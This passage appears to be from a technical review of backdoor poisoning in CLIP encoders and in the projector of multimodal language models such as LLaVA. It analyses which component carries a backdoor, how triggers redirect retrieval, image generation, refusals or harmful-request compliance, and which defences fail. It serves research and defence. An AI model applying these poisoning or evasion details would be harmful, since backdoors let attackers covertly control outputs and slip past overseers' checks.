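| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | Image encoder |
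| ContrastivePoisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | Image encoder |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | Text encoder |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | Weak |

Xiang and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative sanity checks, which they did not tune. The results could not have helped with tuning, because every signal was either 0.0004 or at least about 0.9, and where a carrier emerged, its ratio was at least 0.9999. A signal threshold of 0.01 or 0.5 would have led to the same labels.

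The choice could matter more in a search engine. A backdoor that ranks an advertiser's product first for 4% of triggered queries might be worth money, but the procedure would classify it as weak.

### Why the image encoder carries an attack on both modalities

The result for Liang-BadCLIP may seem surprising because the attack trains both the image encoder and the text encoder on poisoned image-caption pairs. Liang and colleagues depict both as infected in the original paper on the attack (2024).

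However, the two encoders have very different things to learn. The trigger is a small patch in the picture, while the captions in the poisoned pairs are natural descriptions of the target, such as bananas. Liang and colleagues chose natural captions because an attacker usually can't change the text that a deployed classifier uses. A clean CLIP model already gives these captions suitable vectors, so training can match the poisoned pairs by moving the vectors of the patched pictures towards them.

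In zero-shot classification, the text encoder also cannot react to the patch, because it receives the same ten category phrases whether or not the patch is present. It could contribute to the backdoor only if training had moved the vector for "airplane" to where a clean image encoder already puts patched pictures. The $a_{01}$ value of 0.0994 shows that this did not happen to any useful extent.

Liang and colleagues optimised their patch so that clean CLIP would already associate it with the target, which means the weights need to change less. Ideally for the attacker, the patch would fool even an unmodified model, which would make it an adversarial example. In Xiang and colleagues' reproduction, the patch had no visible effect on clean CLIP, which scored 0.0992, so the attack depends on the altered weights.

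*InverTune* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP-type models, offers some independent support. It reports that images with the Liang-BadCLIP trigger formed a new cluster in the image features. We would expect this if the image encoder had learned to treat the patch specially, but a conspicuous patch might also cause some clustering in a clean model. The swap is stronger evidence because it changes the encoder and measures the result.

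These results don't rule out changes to the text encoder's weights. Xiang and colleagues say their diagnosis describes what carries the observable risk, not which parameters the attack corrupted. Because $a_{10}$ is already 0.9993, a poisoned text encoder could barely raise the success rate, and this metric would not reveal any help it gives.

### Why the signal check comes first

The four values for ToxicTextCLIP are 0.0013, 0.0011, 0.0011 and 0.0009. The fully poisoned model produced the target slightly less often than the clean one. The signal is 0.0004, so the procedure returns "weak" and stops.

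Without that check, we would divide tiny differences by another tiny difference:

$$\text{VRS} = \text{TRS} = \frac{0.0011 - 0.0013}{0.0009 - 0.0013} = 0.5 \qquad \text{CSS} = \frac{0.0009 - 0.0011}{0.0009 - 0.0013} = 0.5$$

Taken at face value, these ratios would mean that each encoder produces half of a substantial backdoor. The rule would not name a carrier here, but only because the three ratios happen to tie. If $a_{10}$ had been 0.0009 instead of 0.0011, VRS would have been 1.0 and the other two ratios 0.5, and the rule would have named the image encoder as the carrier. The same small change in $a_{01}$ would have made it name the text encoder.

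If the test used 10,000 inputs, a change of 0.0002 would amount to two inputs. Sampling error for a share this small would be about 0.0004, as large as the signal itself. The constant $\epsilon$ does not help because it is 40,000 times smaller than the signal.

An attack may also be labeled "weak" because the association does not exist in a form that either encoder can reproduce, or because the reproduced attack failed. ToxicTextCLIP did poorly in its native test, so we can infer little from its label about a successful version of the attack.

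### Predicting exposure before looking at the matrix

Xiang and colleagues use the swap to predict which group of interfaces a backdoor will affect before they consult the exposure matrix. If the image encoder carries the backdoor, it should show up in systems that reuse that encoder. If the text encoder carries it, it should show up in systems that score typed queries. For a weak case, they predict no stable group of exposed interfaces.

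All four checkpoints in which a single encoder carries the backdoor behaved as predicted. Reused image features exposed the three image-triggered attacks, and BadTextTower's triggered queries always returned a target first in targeted retrieval. Xiang and colleagues set aside Bai-BadCLIP because it needs both an image trigger and a trained prompt, and ToxicTextCLIP because its signal was too small.

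Four successes out of four is weak evidence. Even if the cases were independent, a rule that was right only 47% of the time would get all four right about 5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues present the count as a summary of this audit, not as an estimate of how well the rule generalises.

The four cases are weaker than four independent tests for several reasons:

- The design of two attacks largely settled their swap results in advance. BadEncoder trains the image encoder and BadTextTower trains only the text encoder, so exchanging the other encoder should change nothing. These cases are useful checks that the procedure works, but only Liang-BadCLIP and ContrastivePoisoning left the carrier open.
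- A much simpler rule would also have scored four out of four: assume that the carrier is whichever encoder receives the trigger. The two rules disagree about ToxicTextCLIP, which has a text trigger but no measurable carrier, and that case does not count towards the score.
- The diagnosis and the matrix overlap. The value of $a_{11}$ for each image-triggered attack is the same number as its zero-shot classification score in the matrix. That column therefore cannot confirm the prediction, which leaves the reuse of image features as the main new test.

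Predictions about where a backdoor will be absent have even less support, given the doubts about whether the retrieval tests contained a working trigger.

Knowing which component carries a backdoor also doesn't predict exposure, because some image-triggered attacks almost never succeed when a new classifier reuses the image features. In their original paper, Liang and colleagues measured a 99.14% success rate for Liang-BadCLIP in this setting, but at most 0.18% for five other attacks. Nobody reported branch swaps for these checkpoints, but if the image encoder carries their backdoors too, a system can use that encoder without exposing the backdoor. A branch swap narrows the search, but someone still has to test the product.

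### When either encoder is enough

The procedure has a blind spot for redundant carriers. Suppose a malicious supplier has trained the image encoder to react to a patch and the text encoder to react to a nonsense word. An auditor who knows both triggers puts both into every test and gets these invented results:

| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | 0.10 | 0.94 |
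| Poisoned image encoder | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The signal is 0.88, so the case is clearly not weak. The ratios are:

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{0.86}{0.88} = 0.98 \qquad \text{TRS} = \frac{0.84}{0.88} = 0.95 \qquad \text{CSS} = \frac{0.02}{0.88} = 0.02$$

VRS and TRS both exceed 0.70 and differ by only about 0.02, so the rule does not single out either encoder. The backdoor is not coupled either, because each poisoned encoder is sufficient on its own. None of the four labels fits this backdoor, although it works 98% of the time.

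The missing label does not mean that the model has no backdoor. Replacing the image encoder with a clean one would reduce the backdoor's success rate only from 98% to 94%, and replacing the text encoder instead would reduce it only to 96%, so the owner would have to replace both.

The auditor can recognise this situation from the existing measurements by extending the rule to report "either encoder suffices" whenever VRS and TRS both exceed 0.70. The auditor could also repeat the swap with one trigger at a time. The patch alone should then point to the image encoder, and the nonsense word alone to the text encoder.

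The rule can also fail to give a label when a component carries only part of the backdoor effect. If the poisoned image encoder alone produces 60% of the effect and the text encoder alone produces nothing, VRS is 0.60 and CSS is 0.40, so neither passes 0.70. Reporting the four measurements alongside the label avoids most of these problems.

### What the probe requires

A branch swap requires knowing the trigger and the target, so it suits researchers reproducing known attacks or investigators who have already recovered a trigger. It also requires an interface in which the backdoor works, because a test that cannot activate the backdoor produces a small signal no matter which component carries it.

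The second requirement is a clean reference checkpoint with the same architecture and a compatible vector space. Xiang and colleagues had one because they built all the poisoned models from the same clean weights. An image encoder from an independently trained CLIP model might produce vectors of the right dimension that can't be meaningfully compared with those from the other model's text encoder.

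Such a failed combination could be hard to notice because, if it classified pictures at random, it would output "airplane" about 10% of the time, the same as the clean model's score in the CIFAR-10 test. An auditor can rule this out by checking that each mixed model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

The reference must also be free of the backdoor under investigation. If both checkpoints contained it, $a_{00}$ and $a_{11}$ would both be high, the signal would be close to zero, and the procedure would classify the case as weak. The auditor should therefore question the reference if $a_{00}$ is high.

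Finally, the model must have replaceable parts. CLIP is unusually convenient because its encoders work separately until the final comparison. Multimodal language models need additional probes for the connector. With $n$ replaceable parts, there are $2^n$ combinations of clean and poisoned parts, so two encoders give four combinations, while an encoder, a connector and a language model give eight.

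### Swapping and activation patching

Activation patching is a related method from research on the inner workings of neural networks. An activation is a value the network computes while processing an input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs a language model on the Louvre prompt, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark.

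Activation patching and branch swapping are both causal tests, because the researcher changes something inside the system and observes the effect on the output. Activation patching normally uses one model and two inputs, while a branch swap uses two models and the same inputs.

This difference matters for a backdoored CLIP model. Copying the image vector from a run with the trigger patch into a run on the same picture without it would always reproduce the backdoor's output, because both runs use the same text phrases. The experiment would therefore point to the image encoder's output even if poisoning had changed only the text encoder. A branch swap can show which encoder the poisoning changed.

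Activation patching can also work across two models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) copied activations from fine-tuned language models into the original Llama-7B. This improved the original model's ability to track which object was in which box, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models' internal representations had stayed similar.

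Swapping a whole CLIP encoder is equivalent to this kind of cross-model patching at the encoder's output. The encoder receives only the picture or the text, and the rest of CLIP receives only the resulting vector, so the swap has the same effect as inserting the vector that the other encoder would have produced.

Inside an encoder, the equivalence breaks down, because a component can pass on a signal that originated elsewhere. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two approaches on language models before and after training to follow instructions. They moved the weights of one small component at a time into the original model and measured how much of the gap between the models closed:

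$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F(\text{original with one new component}) - F(\text{original})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{original})}$$

Here $F$ measures the strength of an internal signal associated with the instruction. VRS has the same form, with a whole image encoder as the component and the attack success rate as $F$.

In a task about writing in capital letters, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, which move information between words. Weight patching pointed more to individual neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the attention heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the original model recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads probably collect and pass on a signal that the neurons help to create. Someone trying to remove a backdoor could similarly repair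 components that only pass on its signal, leaving the source in place.

Inserting a part into a model that lacks a behaviour tests whether the part is sufficient for that behaviour, and removing it from a model that has the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that when either of two parts is enough, inserting them one at a time finds both, but removing them one at a time finds neither. When both parts are needed, removal finds both and insertion finds neither. VRS and TRS are insertion tests. The removal tests use the same four measurements: $a_{11} - a_{01}$ is the drop from cleaning the image encoder, and $a_{11} - a_{10}$ is the drop from cleaning the text encoder. For Liang-BadCLIP these drops are 0.9000 and 0.0001, so the image encoder is both sufficient and necessary.

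Redundancy also occurs in real language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that become active when a researcher disables another head, in one case making up for about 70% of the lost effect. Components within one of CLIP's encoders might compensate for each other in this way, but the two encoders cannot do so during a run because neither receives the other's activations.

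Both methods share some weaknesses. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of altered input can change which components appear important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can put a network into internal states it would never normally reach, and recommends combining several kinds of intervention and testing the result on new examples. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that activation patching requires many runs and that the researcher must already know which behaviour to test. A branch swap also requires knowing the behaviour in advance, but it needs only four evaluations.

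The swap takes little compute, but it does not show which of the roughly 150 weight arrays in each audited CLIP encoder matter. Sun and colleagues' method can test single neurons, but testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A faster approximation took less than half a minute for either model and agreed with the exact method on 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one. Those experiments concerned instruction following, and the method's accuracy on backdoors could be different.

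## Poisoned captions and poisoned text encoders

CLIP can learn a poisoned image-caption pair through either encoder, so poisoned captions do not necessarily put the backdoor in the text encoder. ContrastivePoisoning gives patched images false captions, yet the branch swap showed that its backdoor was in the image encoder.

### Either encoder can learn a false caption

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* reports an early test in which a trigger-free attack made searches for boats return images of dogs. The researchers also made searches for sheep return images of aeroplanes, and they repeated the training for both attacks with one encoder frozen at a time.

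| Encoder trained | Sheep: average best rank | Sheep: H@1 | Boats: average best rank | Boats: H@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | 0.280 | 15.3 | 0.012 |
| Image encoder only | 3.0 | 0.200 | 17.6 | 0.008 |
| Text encoder only | 3.5 | 0.256 | 23.2 | 0.032 |
| Neither | 47.9 | 0.000 | 126.7 | 0.004 |

Each encoder could learn most of the false association when trained alone, and which one looks more vulnerable depends on the metric. Training only the image encoder gave targets better average ranks, while training only the text encoder put a target first more often. For boats, the difference in first-place results is tiny, about eight successes against two, if there were 250 queries, as the 0.004 steps in the scores suggest. When both encoders were trained, poisoning moved the image vectors further than the text vectors.

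Freezing one encoder shows what the other can learn alone, but not how learning is divided between them when both are trained. A branch swap addresses that question.

### ToxicTextCLIP and its weak reproduction

ToxicTextCLIP adds a trigger to this kind of attack. Yao and colleagues left the pictures unaltered and paired some pictures of boats with captions that described other subjects and contained the trigger. They wanted any query with the trigger to return pictures of boats. Much of their work went into choosing and rewriting captions so that they would read naturally and the model would learn the association well.

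CLIP models were trained from scratch on one million image-caption pairs. In the version with a one-word trigger, about 100 of these pairs were poisoned. On COCO captions with the trigger added, the rate of first-place hits was 92.66%, compared with 0.38% for an unpoisoned model. An attack that used randomly chosen captions reached 72.13%. The CleanCLIP defence reduced the 92.66% rate only to 90.66%, while SafeCLIP, which separates suspicious pairs during training, reduced it to 29.72%.

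So poisoned captions can give an attacker control over text queries. The retrieval scores don't reveal which encoder learned the association, though.

The reproduction by Xiang and colleagues was much weaker, so they tried to strengthen it before drawing conclusions. They trained eight variants that differed in the amount of poison, the length of training and the way captions were chosen. They picked the variant with the best native score and checked whether it also did better when triggered text served as a query. The last two columns show how much the trigger changed H@1 in text reranking and in a related test of whether it promotes the target in retrieval.

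| Variant | Native H@5 | Reranking change | Promotion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.075 | −0.025 | −0.105 |
| Double poison, double training | 0.215 | −0.050 | −0.125 |
| Double poison | 0.090 | 0.000 | −0.100 |
| Triple poison | 0.085 | −0.055 | −0.160 |
| Double training | 0.075 | −0.085 | −0.420 |
| Double both, second caption method | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Double both, larger caption pool | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.070 |
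| Double both, keyword captions | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The best variant nearly tripled the native score, but its reranking change fell from −0.025 to −0.050. No variant promoted the target in either test. Xiang and colleagues conclude that poison can enter through text without making the text encoder carry it reliably.

That conclusion is sound for these eight checkpoints, but it may not hold for ToxicTextCLIP in general. Even the best variant brought a target into the top five only 21.5% of the time, while Yao and colleagues reported 98.87%. Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's pretrained weights, so a small amount of poison had to override associations learned from 400 million pairs, whereas Yao and colleagues trained new models on a much smaller dataset. A successful ToxicTextCLIP checkpoint might well carry the backdoor in its text encoder, but nobody has reported a branch swap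 on one.

The apparent decline in reranking is also too small to interpret. The scores move in steps of 0.005, which suggests 200 lists, so the difference between −0.025 and −0.050 would amount to five lists.

### Why a negative change is no sign of safety

In one COCO example, ToxicTextCLIP's trigger did not achieve what the attacker planned, but it still moved an aircraft picture from first place to third. A query that demotes a product could be useful to a competitor, because another item takes the higher place.

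The sign also depends on where the target started. The baseline's reranking test left almost no room for a rise, so a real but modest upward effect would have been almost undetectable there.

The variant with double training had a promotion change of −0.420, which is far from zero. Some of that fall might also occur in a clean model, so an auditor would have to subtract the change that the same queries cause in a clean checkpoint. If a large fall remained, the poisoned checkpoint would have learned some response to the trigger, even if not the one the attacker wanted.

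### BadTextTower

The text encoder did not carry the backdoor in any of the five attacks in the main DIFE audit. Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower to find out what a backdoor there would do. They altered only the text encoder, so that a phrase about cars containing the trigger would act like a phrase about airplanes. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained at 97.97%.

The researchers' main measure is the query hijack rate. They add the trigger to the car phrase, one of ten category phrases used for zero-shot classification, and measure the share of airplane pictures that match this altered phrase better than any other, including the one for airplanes. BadTextTower scored 0.991. The rate stayed at or above 0.991 when the researchers tried a second trigger and replaced cars with birds or cats, but airplanes were the target in every test.

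The backdoor also worked in more realistic tests. In the COCO search for cars, the trigger raised H@1 by 0.525 and H@5 from 0 to 1, so every triggered query returned an aircraft among the first five results. In the test with 500 groups of generated pictures, clean CLIP selected the target 24.8% of the time with an ordinary query, while BadTextTower selected it every time with a triggered query.

That comparison changes both the checkpoint and the query, so it doesn't fully isolate the backdoor's effect. Still, a nonsense string would be unlikely to produce a perfect score in a clean model. The COCO comparison is better controlled because it uses the same checkpoint with and without the trigger.

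BadTextTower's exposure was 0.0017 when a classifier used only the image vectors. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the image side is nearly clean. But in their main matrix, they mark the same kind of interface as not applicable to BadTextTower because its trigger cannot enter there, so any classifier that worked normally would have produced a low score. Better evidence is that training did not change the image encoder's weights, and that the backdoor followed the text encoder in the branch swap.

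### The same hijack rate from the other encoder

Xiang and colleagues also trained versions of BadTextTower that differed in which parts of CLIP they trained, including a control in which they trained only the image encoder.

| Part trained | Query hijack rate | Targeted retrieval H@1 | Reranking change in H@1 | Image-only exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.0017 |
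| Text embeddings and projection only | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.0018 |
| Both encoders | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.0019 |
| Image encoder | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.0031 |

The control has the same hijack rate as the main version, although its text encoder is clean. This is possible because the hijack rate depends on the image-text score, and either encoder can change that score. For an airplane picture $x$, the attack needs this order:

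$$s(x, \text{car}) < s(x, \text{airplane}) < s(x, \text{car with trigger})$$

The first inequality keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary phrases, and the second causes the hijack. Training can produce this ordering by moving the triggered phrase towards airplane pictures or airplane pictures towards the triggered phrase. A clean text encoder already gives the triggered and plain phrases slightly different vectors, so the image encoder can be trained to move airplane pictures towards the triggered one.

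A hijack rate of 0.991 therefore shows that the backdoor works, but not where it is. The perfect score in targeted retrieval doesn't locate it either, since all four versions have that score. Low image-only exposure also fails to distinguish the versions, because it is 0.0031 even in a model where only the image encoder changed.

Reranking separates the two models, and Xiang and colleagues say the control does not reproduce the full pattern of a text-encoder backdoor. But the reranking figure is the change in how often the target ranks first when the trigger is added, and they don't report how often the control ranked it first without the trigger. If the target ranked first in every triggered list, as it did in targeted retrieval, a change of 0.215 would mean that it already ranked first in 78.5% of lists without the trigger. For the main version, that share was only 3.5%.

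A plausible reason for such a high starting level is that the control's text encoder is clean, so the triggered car phrase probably remains close to the plain one. An image encoder that moves airplane pictures towards one phrase would then move them towards the other as well. Ordinary searches for cars would return airplanes, leaving the trigger little room to improve their rank. Alternatively, the trigger may have had a weak effect. The difference matters in practice because a buyer might notice a search engine that confuses cars with airplanes. Reporting the two levels separately would show which explanation is correct.

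To find which encoder carries the backdoor, an auditor has to intervene on the encoders themselves. Each of these two models has only one altered encoder, so we can predict what swapping in a clean one would do. Replacing the text encoder would remove BadTextTower's backdoor but leave the control's hijack rate at 0.991. Replacing the image encoder would remove the control's backdoor but leave BadTextTower's in place. The hijack rate is a suitable metric for this experiment if the auditor compares it across all four combinations of suspect and clean encoders.

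### Text encoders in image generators

Whether a backdoor in CLIP can affect an image generator depends on which encoder contains it. Generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, but not its image encoder, to turn a prompt into vectors that guide the generation of a picture. A generator that used the control's clean text encoder would therefore not inherit the control's backdoor, despite the hijack rate of 0.991. BadTextTower could affect a generator, but Xiang and colleagues tested it only to evaluate pictures that a clean generator had already made.

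*Rickrolling the Artist* had demonstrated backdoors in text encoders four years earlier, so BadTextTower fills a gap among the attacks in the audit, not in the literature as a whole. *Rickrolling the Artist* altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. One lookalike character in a prompt could make the generator ignore the visible request and follow a hidden description. In other versions, the trigger changed only an attribute of the picture, for example by turning it from colour to black and white.

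A generated picture has no single correct label, so the researchers could not calculate a normal attack success rate. Instead, they used a clean CLIP model to measure how well the pictures matched the hidden description. The match remained good even with 32 backdoors in one encoder. The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and it had trouble changing the appearance of celebrities.

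This, together with the same encoder's redirected searches of LAION-5B and the results for BadTextTower, is reasonable evidence that text-encoder backdoors can carry over between systems that read prompts or queries. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for retrieval, generation and classification, and proposes a way to scan text encoders for backdoors.

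### Damage without a trigger

A poisoned text encoder can also harm users who never type the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, reproduced the black-and-white attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* and gave the generator ordinary prompts. Some requests for "a black and white photo" now produced colour pictures. To measure the damage, they compared the vectors that the clean and poisoned encoders gave to the same prompt $t$:

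$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \cos\big(v_{\text{clean}}(t),\, v_{\text{poisoned}}(t)\big)$$

A drift of 0 means the vector still points the same way. Chen and Zhu used 120 prompts related to the target, such as requests for greyscale photos of various subjects, and 120 neutral prompts. The average drift for the related prompts was 9.43 times as large as for the neutral ones in the black-and-white attack, and 3.17 times as large in an attack that targeted a blurry style. In the black-and-white attack, the match between prompts and the resulting pictures fell by up to 33.4% for related prompts and hardly changed for neutral ones.

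Standard quality tests can miss this because few of their captions ask for black-and-white pictures. That is consistent with *Rickrolling the Artist*, which reported little loss of quality on general captions.

The evidence is much weaker when the target is an object. In an attack with dogs as the target, average drift was only 1.50 times as large for related prompts, and Chen and Zhu found no significant difference in how well the pictures matched (p = 0.83). They argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered, but their results are thin support for a separate problem with dogs. At the 5% mark, the match score had fallen by 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for neutral ones, but at the 1% mark, scores for neutral prompts had fallen slightly further.

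The damage also complicates repairs. Some defences edit the encoder's response to a known trigger so that the trigger no longer affects the picture. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the drift in place, because prompts without the trigger still go through the altered weights. They suggest realigning the whole encoder with a clean reference on a wide range of prompts.

An attack's effect on ordinary prompts seems to depend on how much of the text encoder it changes. Chen and Zhu also tested a backdoor that changes only the vector of one placeholder word in the encoder. For most ordinary prompts, including requests for black-and-white pictures, the match between prompt and picture barely changed.

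## Backdoors in the connector between encoder and language model

Unlike CLIP, a multimodal language model has a small connector between its encoder and its language model, where a backdoor can be placed. Developers often adapt such a model to a new task by retraining only the connector. Wang and colleagues point out that LLaVA's developers also publish connector weights as a separate download.

### Why such a small part is enough

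In the formula $y = L(C(E(x)), q)$, the language model $L$ receives the image $x$ only as the connector's output, $C(E(x))$. A poisoned connector can therefore turn an image containing the trigger into vectors that cause the language model to refuse, even if the encoder and the language model are both clean. The connector does not have to store the wording of the refusal, because the language model can already write one.

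The same bottleneck limits the attacker. LLaVA-1.5's connector, or projector, is a two-layer network:

$$C(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is an image token, the encoder's vector for one small region of the picture. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The projector handles the tokens one at a time, so it cannot combine information from different parts of the picture. A trigger can therefore work only if the clean encoder preserves its effect in individual tokens.

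A few image tokens containing the trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Lyu tested this on TrojVLM, an attack that trains the connector, by keeping only the 1% of image tokens that contained the trigger and setting the rest to zero. The attack's success rate remained high.

In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced TrojVLM and five other published attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B by training only the projector. All six succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on three other models when they activated the backdoor with the kind of input they had poisoned, and other kinds often worked too. One of the three, ChatBridge, has a connector that selects and compresses the encoder's output, so the weakness is not limited to LLaVA's design.

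Overall weight similarity is a poor way to tell a poisoned connector from a clean one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between poisoned and clean weights was 0.998 for a connector poisoned with images and above 0.97 for those poisoned with audio or text. A cosine of 0.97 still corresponded to a change about 24% as large as the clean weights, but ordinary retraining can also change weights substantially.

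Retraining the poisoned connector on clean data did not reliably repair it. After 20 rounds, the image-poisoned connector still produced the target for 81% of crafted images and more than 99% of crafted audio and text inputs. Pruning 40% of the connector reduced the attack's success rate to between 4% and 25%, but also lowered the caption-quality score by about a tenth. Clean retraining worked better against the six older attacks that Zhang and colleagues reproduced, removing nearly all of their effect.

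### Four backdoors that worked and two that failed

ProjLens, a set of analysis methods published in April 2026, gives the most detailed account of how a projector carries a backdoor. The experiments used only LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the encoder and language model frozen and the projector trained on data in which about 10% of the examples were poisoned.

| Trigger | Target behaviour | Success rate | Classifier's F1 score |
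|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | Fixed refusal | 91.80% | 85.68% |
| Green patch | Normal caption plus the attacker's sentence | 98.30% | 82.11% |
| Prohibition sign | Caption about a flying pink elephant | 97.00% | 71.00% |
| Oil-painting style | Compliance with harmful requests | 82.00% | 98.16% |
| Smaller green patch | Fixed refusal | 1.50% | 19.39% |
| Faint noise in a small area | Fixed refusal | 7.65% | 56.12% |

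The smaller patch had a quarter of the area of the successful one, and the ProjLens developers think it failed because it affected too few image tokens. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the faint noise also failed despite covering as much of the picture as the successful patch. Its visual effect was probably too weak. The targets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger. These failures do not mean that projectors are safe from small triggers in general, since one of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues reproduced used a patch.

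### Can a classifier see the trigger in the projector's output?

If a backdoor works, the projector's output must differ in some way between triggered and clean pictures, because the language model has no other information about the image. The ProjLens developers trained a small classifier to look for this difference. Its input was the average of the projected tokens:

$$\bar{e}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_p(h_j)$$

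$C_p$ is the poisoned projector and $N$ is the number of image tokens. The last column of the table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall $R$ (the share of triggered pictures it caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The two failed backdoors have the lowest F1 scores. The developers conclude that an attack succeeds only if the projector turns the trigger into a distinguishable feature, and they describe a positive correlation between F1 score and success rate. That correlation comes entirely from the two failed backdoors. Among the four working ones, the oil-painting trigger was the easiest to detect but the least successful, while the prohibition sign was the hardest to detect but worked 97% of the time.

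The score for the prohibition sign is also low in absolute terms. Each test picture appeared once with the trigger and once without, so a classifier that labelled every picture as triggered would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. The trained classifier's F1 score was 71.0%. The language model evidently detects the sign much better than the classifier does, probably because it receives every token separately, whereas averaging dilutes a small sign among hundreds of tokens.

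A high score does not prove poisoning either, because an oil-painting filter alters the whole picture, and a classifier could probably recognise the filter in a clean projector's output. Running the same test on a clean projector would show how much of the separation came from the poisoning.

### Removing and restoring part of the weight change

The next probe looks at the weights. For each of the projector's two layers, the ProjLens developers subtracted the clean matrix $W^c$ from the poisoned one $W^p$ and split the difference into simple pieces, a procedure called singular value decomposition:

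$$\Delta W = W^p - W^c = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece measures how far an input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of the direction $u_i$ to the output. If a few pieces accounted for nearly all the change, an auditor might suspect that the training had taught the projector one narrow behavior.

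The projectors showed no such pattern. In the second layer, the strongest piece accounted for less than half of the change in the oil-painting attack and about a fifth in the others. The developers also looked for neurons that responded only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign detector. In the refusal attack, the distributions of neuron activity were almost identical for clean and triggered pictures. That rules out a large group of trigger neurons, but a handful among the projector's 4,096 hidden neurons would hardly show up in a plot of the whole distribution.

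The strongest pieces nevertheless turned out to matter. Let $\Delta W_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ pieces. The developers tested removal and restoration:

$$W_{\text{removed}} = W^p - \Delta W_k \qquad\qquad W_{\text{restored}} = W^c + \Delta W_k$$

The table shows the effect of removing one or two pieces from a single layer. The scores measure normal performance, evidently on triggered pictures, so a rise means the backdoor has weakened.

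| Attack and measure | Before | Layer 1, one piece | Layer 1, two pieces | Layer 2, one piece | Layer 2, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (correct answers) | 6.01% | 20.77% | 70.49% | 65.57% | 70.49% |
| Added sentence (caption score) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Pink elephant (caption score) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Harmful compliance (harmless answers) | 28.91% | 86.91% | 81.05% | 37.89% | 52.15% |

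Removing a single piece from the first layer raised the share of harmless answers from 29% to 87%. In the pink elephant case, removing pieces from the second layer worked better. A defender would therefore have to choose both a layer and a number of pieces, and removing more does not always help. In the refusal attack, removing five pieces from either layer lowered accuracy from 70.49% to about 62%, and some of those pieces may have held ordinary skills learned in the same round of training.

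The evidence is weak for the attack that adds a sentence to the caption. Its caption score barely rose with cuts to the first layer and fell with cuts to the second. The score is also a poor measure for this attack, because the poisoned model still describes the picture and only appends a sentence. The share of captions that still contained the sentence would be more informative.

In the restoration test, the same pieces were added to a clean projector to see whether they could create a backdoor. Adding one piece gave a success rate of 0%. Adding three pieces to each of the two layers, about 40,000 numbers or 0.2% of the projector, gave 75.4%, and the highest reported rate was 89.1%. The difference from the removal results would make sense if the backdoor needs several pieces at once, since removing any necessary piece can disable it but adding only one does not recreate it.

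Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found something similar in text-only language models, where the strongest directions of a weight difference corresponded to newly learned behaviours. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, could read part of the trigger phrase from the early layers of small language models, but restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor's success rate at 0.97, so the trace was a by-product of the backdoor. The ProjLens removal test is stronger evidence because changing the weights also changed the behaviour.

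Zhang and colleagues tried the ProjLens removal method on the six attacks they had reproduced. They measured success on a system that discards some image tokens, a common way to save computation.

| Attack | Success after removal |
|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.00% |
| ISSBA | 0.00% |
| VLOOD | 1.30% |
| WaNet | 16.93% |
| Blended | 28.78% |
| TrojVLM | 90.49% |

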